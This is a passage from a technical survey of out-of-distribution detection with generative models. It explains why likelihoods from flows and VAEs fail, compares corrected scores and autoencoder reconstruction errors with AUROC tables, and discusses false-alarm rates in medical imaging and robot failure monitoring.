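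*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) applies the same account in a later method, which reduces the failure by manipulating entropy with guidance from a pretrained encoder.

### Thin surfaces in a large space

Many researchers think that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A model trained on such data by maximum likelihood can find the surface but learn the wrong distribution on it. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) call this manifold overfitting in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*.

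In their simplest example, a source produces −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, and the model is a mixture of two Gaussians centred on those points. Changing the model's weights from the correct 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.58 nats, but halving the width of the Gaussians raises it by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model with the wrong weights can therefore have a higher likelihood than one twice as wide with the right weights, and the likelihood grows without limit as the width shrinks. At any fixed width, the right weights still give the higher likelihood, so the example shows that a model with a high likelihood can have the wrong weights, but not that training must produce such a model. A VAE they trained on this source gave the point 1 a probability of about 0.53.

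Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen on smooth surfaces in any number of dimensions. The noise that developers add to pixel values stops the likelihood from growing without limit, but the team found that the problem persists when data lie only close to a surface. To fix this, they compress the data first and then fit a density to the codes.

Manifold overfitting can't by itself explain the high scores of house numbers. In the theorem, the density falls to zero away from the surface, and house numbers should be away from the surface of animal photographs. To explain those scores, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that the model also concentrates density around the unfamiliar images, on a surface with fewer dimensions and therefore almost no volume.

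Their example has three dimensions. Familiar data form a thin disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The model wrongly adds a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and gives it a small share δ of the probability mass. The density is higher at the centre of the thread than at the centre of the disc when ε is less than about σδ. If σ is 1, ε is 0.0001 and δ is 0.001, the thread has a thousandth of the mass but ten times the disc's density at its centre. Each further direction in which the thread is thinner than the disc multiplies the ratio of the thread's density to the disc's by σ/ε.

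The detector based on this idea estimates the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which one can move from an input without leaving the region of high density. For a flow, it counts the directions in noise space that noticeably change the image. It flags an input if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high but the local dimension is low. These are some of the AUROCs:

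| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both scores | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on digits and house numbers is large, and the method needs no unfamiliar examples for training. However, the figures somewhat overstate the improvement. With two thresholds, many settings give the same rate of false alarms, and Kamkari and colleagues count the one that catches the most unfamiliar images, which a user couldn't identify. The combined score also can't do worse than likelihood on this measure, because one of the available settings ignores the local dimension.

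Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the sources don't overlap, but they reject poor fit as the cause of the failure. They found that models often give a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to their own samples. A model's density is by definition the true density of its own samples, so density can fail to distinguish them from unfamiliar images even without any estimation error.

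But the finding also counts against the models, because generated samples almost always scored lower than real familiar images. If a model matched its source, the two would score alike. The finding shows that exact density fails for a source that behaves like a trained flow. Researchers still dispute whether a real collection of photographs behaves that way.

### Why the failure is rare in tables

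If the failure comes from the way models handle images, it may not occur with other kinds of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on all 47 tables in ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained it on half of the normal rows in each table, flagged rows with a low likelihood, and compared it with 13 other detectors. The flow had the best average AUROC, 0.858 against 0.836 for the runner-up. It scored below 0.6 on five tables and below 0.5 on only one of them, yeast, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the other detectors also scored below 0.5.

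None of the 47 tables met the paper's definition of the failure, but the definition is demanding. Most of the other detectors must beat the flow, and even the smallest winning margin must exceed a threshold, initially set at 0.3 or more. If just one of the winning detectors beats the flow narrowly, the table does not count as a failure. The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. On nine of 10 further sets of features extracted from images and text, the flow beat the six other neural-network detectors.

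One of the two reasons Kim and colleagues give for the difference is the number of dimensions. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an entropy advantage can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of nearly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With faces as the training data, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. Both of the higher values are still below 0.5, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

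The other reason is that columns in a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels, which leaves a flow fewer shortcuts. Kim and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of four image datasets at no more than 2% of the number of pixel values. For four of the tables, their estimates were between 39% and 81% of the number of columns. They left out raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of closely related columns. Their explanation suggests that likelihood is most prone to fail on tables of that kind.

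### Telling the two explanations apart

If the sources don't overlap and the fitted model is at fault, a good enough model must detect unfamiliar inputs, so detection should eventually improve as models fit better. If density is the wrong score, a better fit might not improve detection.

Comparisons of stronger and weaker models have mostly not shown such an improvement. Li and colleagues found that flows that fitted celebrity faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. On tabular data, Kim and colleagues found that the more complex RealNVP detected anomalies less well than the simple flow. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that the changes to flows that improved detection made the likelihood worse. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that larger models tended to detect better, but only after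 the likelihood was corrected for each image's complexity.

None of this refutes Zhang and colleagues, because these comparisons measure fit by the likelihood of familiar data. That likelihood contains almost no information about the density at house numbers, so a model could improve greatly on animals and vehicles and remain just as wrong about house numbers. This also makes their explanation hard to test on photographs, where nobody can measure the model's error directly.

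Artificial sources avoid that difficulty. Kim and colleagues trained flows on one Gaussian and tested them on another with the same entropy and a different mean. The exact training density would be higher on average for inputs from the first Gaussian. But with most settings, the flows' AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions rose into the thousands. Changing the activation function inside the flows' networks removed the failure, so the fitted model was clearly at fault here.

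That experiment leaves out the difference in entropy that makes house numbers difficult. A closer test would use a complex familiar source and a simple unfamiliar one, both with known densities and no overlap. Researchers could then enlarge the model and the training set and check whether the density at unfamiliar inputs falls below the density at familiar ones. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still cites the failure as a reason generative models lag behind dedicated detectors.

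## Corrected likelihoods and reconstruction errors

Researchers began correcting the likelihood within a year of finding that it fails as a detector, although they still disagree about why it fails. Flagging low-density inputs is the best policy when unfamiliar inputs are distributed uniformly over the input space. Each correction replaces that assumption with another, which is usually left unstated.

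### Comparing with a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the failure in models of genomic sequences as well as images. They blame background statistics, features that many kinds of input share, such as the black area around a garment or a handwritten digit. A model of clothing predicts black pixels well, so it can assign high likelihoods to images of digits, which contain many of them.

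Their remedy is a second model, trained on copies of the training data with some values changed at random. This background model q_b learns the general statistics but less of the content. The detector flags inputs with a low value of

score(x) = ln q(x) − ln q_b(x)

If both models learn the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The best possible test uses a likelihood ratio, and this score replaces the unfamiliar density in that ratio with q_b. The score is therefore ideal when unfamiliar inputs look like randomly altered familiar ones.

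With PixelCNN++, this method reached an AUROC of 0.997 for clothing against digits and 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, according to a comparison by Serrà and colleagues in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. For the second pair, Ren and colleagues chose the settings using greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs as examples of unfamiliar images.

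The results did not carry over to other models. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) got 0.503 for clothing against digits with a VAE. With Glow, they got 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the same score as the raw likelihood. They suggest that a VAE may not separate background from content as an autoregressive model does.

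### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues attribute the failure of likelihood-based detection to the complexity of the input. When they simplified images of random pixels by averaging over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between an image's compressed file size and its log-likelihood under CIFAR-10 models was between −0.90 and −0.96. File size alone separated images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 about as badly as Glow's likelihood did, with AUROCs of 0.077 for file size and 0.083 for Glow.

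Their score subtracts the compressed size from the model's code length:

S(x) = −log₂ q(x) / D − L(x) / D

where L(x) is the size in bits after lossless compression and D is the number of values in the image. A high score means unfamiliar. The next table works this out with Glow's average code lengths from the CIFAR-10 experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues. The compressed sizes of the grey image and the photograph are illustrative. Random pixels need 8 bits per value because they contain nothing to predict.

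| Image | Model (bits per dimension) | Compressor (bits per dimension) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Familiar photograph | 3.46 | 5.00 | −1.54 |
| Random pixels | 15.77 | 8.00 | 7.77 |

The grey image looks the most familiar of the three by likelihood alone, but the photograph does after the subtraction, because it is the only image for which training gives the model an advantage over the compressor.

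This score is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores x in L(x) bits behaves like a model that gives x a probability of 2 to the power −L(x), and this model serves as the density for unfamiliar data. Changing the file format therefore changes that density. When Serrà and colleagues trained Glow on clothing and tested it on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

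With FLIF and a Glow model of CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers, from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs and from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100. These figures compare unfamiliar images with the model's training images. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.618 on the same test, so part of the CIFAR-100 result may reflect only that the model had not seen the images.

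The paper's finding that larger models detect better is also uncertain. The paper reports a score of 0.950 for the largest Glow model on house numbers with PNG in one place, but 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF in another. If the second version is right, changing the compressor could explain most of the apparent gain from model size.

### Density of states

Morningstar and colleagues generalise the typicality test, which checks whether an input's log-likelihood is unusual in either direction. They measure several statistics T₁, T₂ and so on for every training image, and estimate how often each value occurs by placing a small bump at each measured value and adding the bumps up. If kⱼ is the resulting curve for statistic Tⱼ, the score is

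score(x) = Σⱼ ln kⱼ(Tⱼ(x))

and the detector flags low scores. The name comes from physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value, such as an energy.

For Glow, Morningstar and colleagues used the log-likelihood and the two terms that sum to it, the noise term and the volume term. Suppose familiar images have a noise term near −10 and a volume term near 4, while unfamiliar ones have −13 and 7. Both pairs sum to −6, so the two kinds of image have the same log-likelihood, but either term alone can distinguish them. Morningstar and colleagues found this pattern when they tested a model of celebrity faces on CIFAR-10, a pair of datasets that Nalisnick and colleagues had considered impossible for generative models to tell apart.

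All the scores in this table come from the same Glow models:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Typicality | Background ratio | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.064 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.533 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.323 | 0.861 |
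| Celebrity faces | Faces, mirrored | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.945 |

The method assumes that an unfamiliar input will have an unusual value of at least one chosen statistic. Upside-down photographs mostly don't, although a person would notice them at once. The last row shows the opposite problem, since a mirrored face is still an ordinary face and a detector that flags one must be reacting to something other than the content. Adding the logarithms also treats the statistics as independent, which can't be true when one is the sum of the other two. A version that models them jointly, with a one-class support vector machine, raised the value in the fourth row to 0.949.

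### Adding noise to dissimilar inputs

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), Kim and Yoon start from the entropy identity, which shows that simple sources can score high because their entropy is low. They therefore raise the entropy of suspicious inputs before scoring them. When they added noise only to the house-number images, the AUROC came close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.6 brightness levels.

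Noise of that size takes at least 3.4 bits per value to encode, whatever image it is added to. Glow uses about as many bits per value for a CIFAR-10 photograph, so barely visible noise is enough to remove the house-number image's likelihood advantage.

A detector doesn't know in advance which inputs to disturb. Kim and Yoon use a network pretrained on ImageNet to compare each input with the training images. If λ is the highest cosine similarity between their features, the detector computes

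score(x) = ln q(x + e), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ)

An input with a similarity of 0.95 receives noise of about 5 brightness levels, and one with a similarity of 0.8 receives about 20. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs have low similarity scores when measured with a network trained on a large outside collection of photographs.

The flow contributes little to the result. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the full method scored 0.992, and λ alone scored 0.995. Across ten pairs of datasets, the full method beat λ on only one, by 0.0003. When the flow was given only noise of the appropriate strength instead of the image, the method still scored 0.994 on the CIFAR-10 and house numbers pair.

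Kim and Yoon answer with a test in which they replaced λ with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.76. Using these numbers to set the noise raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the flow in this test was a model of house numbers, and its raw likelihood had already scored above 0.99 on the same images. The combined method therefore did better than the random numbers alone but much worse than the flow without added noise.

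### Testing whether the noise looks like noise

A flow turns each familiar image into values that should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk test this directly in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026). A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,072 values, enough to test a single image. Their first measurement is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the sorted values z₁ to z_D with a standard Gaussian:

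A = −D − Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/D] [ln Φ(zᵢ) + ln(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i}))]

where Φ is the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. A is large when the values have the wrong average, spread or shape. The second measurement looks for repeating patterns. It splits the values into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of the power across frequencies by its mean:

C = standard deviation of power / mean power

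C is close to 1 for pure noise and higher when some frequencies dominate. The detector converts A and C into ranks among held-out familiar images and uses the higher rank as its score.

An input whose 3,072 values are all 1 passes the typicality test but would fail the new one. This new test assumes that unfamiliar images alter the distribution of the noise values or produce a regular pattern in them. Images of house numbers often do, and some produce noise with a visible checkerboard.

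The method needs no unfamiliar examples, and its false-alarm rate can be set using familiar images alone. Plain backgrounds are a known weakness because they can leave a flat patch in the noise. This also happens with CIFAR-10 photographs, so the method flags some familiar images.

The researchers also tested CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and snow. The new test's average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. The new test did worst on reduced contrast, with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.70 for density of states.

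### Comparing parts of the model over a batch

K, S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask whether a whole batch of inputs comes from the familiar source. They use a probabilistic circuit, a model that combines simple distributions through weighted averages and products. Each node is a distribution over some of the variables, and the circuit allows many exact calculations that are impossible for other models.

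Let L(x) be the list of probabilities that selected nodes give to the input x, and let μ be the average of L(x) under the model. For a batch of T inputs, the detector computes

distance = ‖ (average of L(x) over the batch) − μ ‖

and flags the batch if the distance exceeds

τ = √[(tr Σ + z √(2 tr Σ²)) / T]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of L(x) under the model, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. μ and Σ can be computed exactly from the circuit, so the method doesn't need held-out familiar data. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs change the average response of at least one selected node.

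K and colleagues tested it on five tables of data, treating one class as familiar and each of the others as unfamiliar. "Likelihood" in the table below means the overall likelihood from the same circuit:

| Batch size | Detected, all nodes | Detected, likelihood | False alarms, all nodes | False alarms, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 27.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
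| 100 | 98.7% | 54.2% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 77.4% | 17.8% | 44.6% |

The method is useless for single inputs but does well with batches of ten or more. How much batching helps is uncertain, because in the same paper's comparison of node types, the recommended nodes had a detection rate of only 36.9% for batches of ten.

False alarms rise with batch size because the threshold τ shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The threshold for 1,000 inputs is a tenth of the threshold for ten, so any fixed difference between the model and the familiar data exceeds the threshold once the batch is large enough. On full-size images of digits, the test flagged 82.3% of batches of 1,000 familiar inputs.

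### Comparisons on the same flow

Published scores are hard to compare because small choices affect them. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the low-resolution images, which made them blurry, and 0.502 when they shrank the high-resolution ones. They therefore shrank the faces and ran every method on the same flows:

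| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Complexity (PNG) | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| Faces | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

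The noise test performs best in every row. Density of states does much worse on faces than in its original paper, where it scored 0.976 with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The complexity correction worsens results when the familiar images are faces.

Kim and Yoon made their own comparison with ResFlow, another normalizing flow:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | Background ratio | Added noise | λ alone |
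|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.851 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| Faces | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.881 | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.341 | 0.087 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The background ratio and the complexity correction can both make a working detector fail, as the last row shows. Adding noise scores highest among the flow-based methods in most rows, but it is the only one that uses a network pretrained on outside photographs. The two tables use different flows, so they don't show whether this method would beat the noise test. There is also no shared benchmark for the circuit method, which has so far handled only discrete data and needs several inputs at once.

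### Wrong score or wrong model

Density of states and the noise test both detect images of house numbers without changing the fitted flow. The flow therefore contains information about unfamiliar images that the density leaves out, which supports the view that density is the wrong score. This evidence is inconclusive, because a better score could also be compensating for errors in the model.

Several other results show such errors directly. The flow does not turn familiar images with plain backgrounds into ordinary Gaussian noise, although it would if it matched its source. The circuit's false alarm rate on real data does not stay near 5% as batches grow, although it would if the circuit matched its source. The rate does stay close to 5% (6% to 7% for the larger batches) for batches sampled from the circuit itself.

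The raw likelihood also gives very different results on the same pair of datasets, depending on the model. For clothing against digits, the AUROC was 0.073 with the flow of Kamkari and colleagues, 0.880 with Kim and Yoon's ResFlow and 0.931 with the VAE of Morningstar and colleagues. An exact density would give a single AUROC, so at least two of these models must be wrong, unless the gap comes from differences in how the researchers prepared the images. Kim and Yoon, for example, enlarged the images and copied the grey values into three colour channels.

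### Points that an autoencoder reconstructs perfectly

Another family of detectors avoids density altogether. An autoencoder compresses an input x into a short code and rebuilds it as x̂, and the detector flags inputs with a large reconstruction error:

error(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / n

where n is the number of values. The assumption is that a network trained only on familiar inputs will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

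Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that this is false for linear autoencoders, building on work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988. Write the input as a row of n numbers, with the average of the training data subtracted. A fully trained linear autoencoder with a code of d numbers learns the d directions in which the training data vary most. If V is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the reconstruction is

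x̂ = x V Vᵀ

The directions are at right angles and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. Now take any point on the learned subspace, which we can write as a = cVᵀ for some code c. Its reconstruction is

a V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a

The error is zero however large c is, so a can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. The error measures only the distance from an input to the subspace, not how far along the subspace the input lies.

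For example, suppose familiar inputs are pairs of nearly equal numbers between −3 and 3, and the code is a single number. The learned subspace is the diagonal line:

| Input | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 1.9), familiar | (2, 2) | 0.01 |
| (3, 1), unfamiliar | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (1000, 1000), unfamiliar | (1000, 1000) | 0 |

The detector catches the second input but rates the third as more familiar than the real data.

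### Nonlinear autoencoders

Most practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the training data, moving further in the same direction no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there and can fail in the same way.

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on artificial two-column data. With ReLU units, they found regions well outside the data where the reconstruction error was lower than for many familiar points. Sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, avoided this. But when the data formed two clusters, sigmoid networks also reconstructed points in a strip between them too well.

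They then trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. They looked for a code that gave a low reconstruction error but lay away from the codes of real digits. The image decoded from it resembled none of the three digits and had an error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training digit had an error of 8.47. With a network trained on 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while real digits had errors of at least 1.61.

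These examples are extreme because the decoder itself produced the images, so a two-number code can represent them fully, which it can't do for real handwriting. The failure appeared only with some choices of digits and some sets of starting weights, and sometimes came and went between passes through the training data. One region of low error contained slanted 1s, which are unusual but genuine. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for images that cause this failure before relying on an autoencoder, since testing it only on familiar data can't show whether it will fail.

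Gong and colleagues proposed a memory bank in 2019 to limit what an autoencoder can reconstruct. The network learns a set of stored codes m₁, m₂ and so on from familiar data, and replaces each input's code with a weighted average of them:

new code = Σᵢ wᵢ mᵢ

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the decoder never receives a code far outside the stored ones. It can still receive blends of stored codes, so some errors between clusters remain possible. Bouman and Heskes add that the memory complicates training and severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct familiar inputs.

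### When reconstruction succeeds

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes familiar data as several components, each with its own directions of variation. An ideal autoencoder could reproduce anything in any one component and nothing else. The paper identifies two ways an autoencoder can fall short of this ideal, which a small example can show.

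Suppose familiar inputs have the form (s, t, 0) or (s, 0, t). A linear autoencoder that reproduces both kinds must also reproduce their sums, and these fill the whole three-dimensional space. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. If the code has room for only one number, the network keeps the direction that both kinds share, which is s, and loses t. They call this meet preference. The table compares a familiar input with an unfamiliar one:

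| What the autoencoder can reproduce | Error on (5, 3, 0), familiar | Error on (5, 1, 1), unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 0 | 0 |
| Only the shared direction | 3 | 0.67 |
| Only the two familiar kinds | 0 | 0.33 |

Only the last autoencoder ranks the two inputs correctly, and it has to be nonlinear to do so. The other two fail because of what they can reproduce, so these results suggest that the problem is the model rather than the score. Nonlinearity alone isn't enough, because ordinary training penalises bad reconstructions of familiar inputs but not good reconstructions of unfamiliar ones.

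Yamaç and colleagues add a penalty of the second kind. They disturb a familiar input x to get x′, feed x′ to the network and call the output y. With d for distance, the extra loss is

d(y, x) + max(0, α d(x′, x) − d(y, x′))

The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed one. Setting α to 0 gives an ordinary denoising autoencoder. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the disturbances reach, so the method relies on unfamiliar inputs resembling the disturbances its designer chose. A second autoencoder can then be trained in the same way on the codes of the first.

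They repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7, using the other seven digits as unfamiliar inputs:

| Autoencoder | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bouman and Heskes' design, two-number code | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code, new loss | 0.897 |
| With a second autoencoder | 0.909 |
| With a second autoencoder and sparse codes | 0.928 |
| With a second autoencoder, sparse codes and masking | 0.929 |

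The original design already detects real digits fairly well, so the images Bouman and Heskes constructed show how badly it can fail rather than how often. The new loss by itself adds only 0.004, which is less than the wider code adds. The second autoencoder helps with the digit 1, which the first reconstructs too well.

The new loss made a much larger difference in a test on damaged photographs. Yamaç and colleagues trained several networks on high-quality images and measured how well reconstruction error detected damage:

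| Damage | Autoencoder | VAE | New loss | New loss, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 | 0.985 |

The ordinary autoencoder reconstructed clean and blurred images almost equally well. The VAE's squared error was nearly nine times lower on the most heavily blurred images than on clean ones, so it favoured simple images, as density models do. Training with the new loss included artificial blur but no rain or underwater scenes, so some of the loss's benefit carries over to kinds of damage absent from training.

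On standard tests, the two-stage method averaged an AUROC of 0.717 when trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, against 0.696 for the best earlier method listed and 0.585 for the memory bank. On a table of heart-rhythm records, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70.8%, against 60.0% and 51.1%. Yamaç and colleagues chose the saved version of each network for these tests using labelled anomalies, which a user facing unknown inputs would not have.

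## Safety-critical detectors and generators

An AUROC doesn't show how many of a detector's alarms will be correct in use, because that also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Similarly, a generator's precision score doesn't show how much harm its implausible samples will cause, because that also depends on whether anyone rejects them before use.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It catches 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That means it misses 10 unfamiliar inputs and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

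By benchmark standards, this is a good detector. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two Gaussians with the same variance, its AUROC is 0.98. A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs:

| Familiar inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
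| 1% | 73 | 27 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 57 | 100 | 30% |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches 17 more unfamiliar inputs and adds about 230 false alarms for each extra catch. This makes sense if a miss does more than 230 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true when a radiologist can recheck a flagged scan in a minute, but a car that brakes hard at every false alarm creates a new danger.

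### Unfamiliar medical images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on six collections of small medical images. In the harder test, the unfamiliar images came from classes left out of training, such as images of diseased patients when the model had seen only healthy ones. In the easier test, they came from the other collections.

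Their own detector adds noise to an image in five steps, and a diffusion model predicts the noise at each step. The score combines the sum of these predictions with the way they change from step to step. The detector flags an image if its score is rare among held-out familiar images. These are some of the average AUROCs:

| Score | Left-out classes | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (Glow) | 0.563 | 0.354 |
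| Typicality (flow) | 0.773 | 0.862 |
| Reconstruction error (diffusion) | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| Noising path (diffusion) | 0.833 | 0.937 |

Likelihood fails here as it did on photographs. When the familiar images came from a COVID-19 collection and the unfamiliar ones from the other collections, Glow's AUROC was 0.090, meaning that it gave the unfamiliar image the higher likelihood in about 91% of pairs.

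The left-out classes are the more relevant test for a hospital, because its staff can already tell a blood cell from a chest X-ray. The average AUROC of 0.833 is still low for rare conditions, and the individual results vary widely, from 0.646 to 0.921. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs followed Gaussian distributions with equal variance, a detector with the average AUROC would catch only 39 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs in the earlier example while raising the same 4,995 false alarms.

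The result depends heavily on the diffusion model's training data. With pneumonia as the left-out condition, a model trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.456, one trained on a large collection of tissue images scored 0.868, and one trained on a mix of several kinds of greyscale medical image scored only 0.597. Without examples of the unfamiliar condition, a hospital would have trouble knowing which model to choose.

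### Robots and vehicles

Many robots now learn by imitating human demonstrations. A diffusion model or a similar generator takes in observations of the robot's surroundings and produces a short sequence of actions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary novelty detector raises an alarm in any new situation, including those the robot can handle. The paper's monitor therefore raises an alarm only when two warning signs appear at once.

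The first sign is a series of unfamiliar observations. The detector for these uses one network with fixed random weights and a second trained to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks tend to disagree on observations very different from those used in training.

The second sign is uncertainty about what to do next. The monitor samples many action sequences and estimates their entropy. Variance would be misleading because it can be high even when all the plans are good, as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Entropy stays fairly low if the samples form tight clusters and rises if they scatter, for instance into the gap between the two routes, where mode interpolation would send the robot into the obstacle.

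Requiring both signs reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Suppose each sign had the error rates of the detector in the first example and the two were independent. False alarms would fall from 4,995 to about 250, and the number of unfamiliar inputs caught would fall from 90 to 81. In practice the signs are related, so Römer and colleagues guarantee only the false-alarm limit that applies to each sign separately. They set the thresholds using only successful runs, so the guarantee does not limit missed failures. Across five simulated and real environments, they report earlier and more accurate warnings than existing methods.

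*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes *Sentinel*, a monitor that combines a detector for erratic actions with a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. Römer and colleagues object that a vision-language model raises an alarm only after something has visibly gone wrong. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that a density-based score from a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model, did best among the scores it compared. This score uses only the robot's observations, so it can miss warning signs in the robot's actions.

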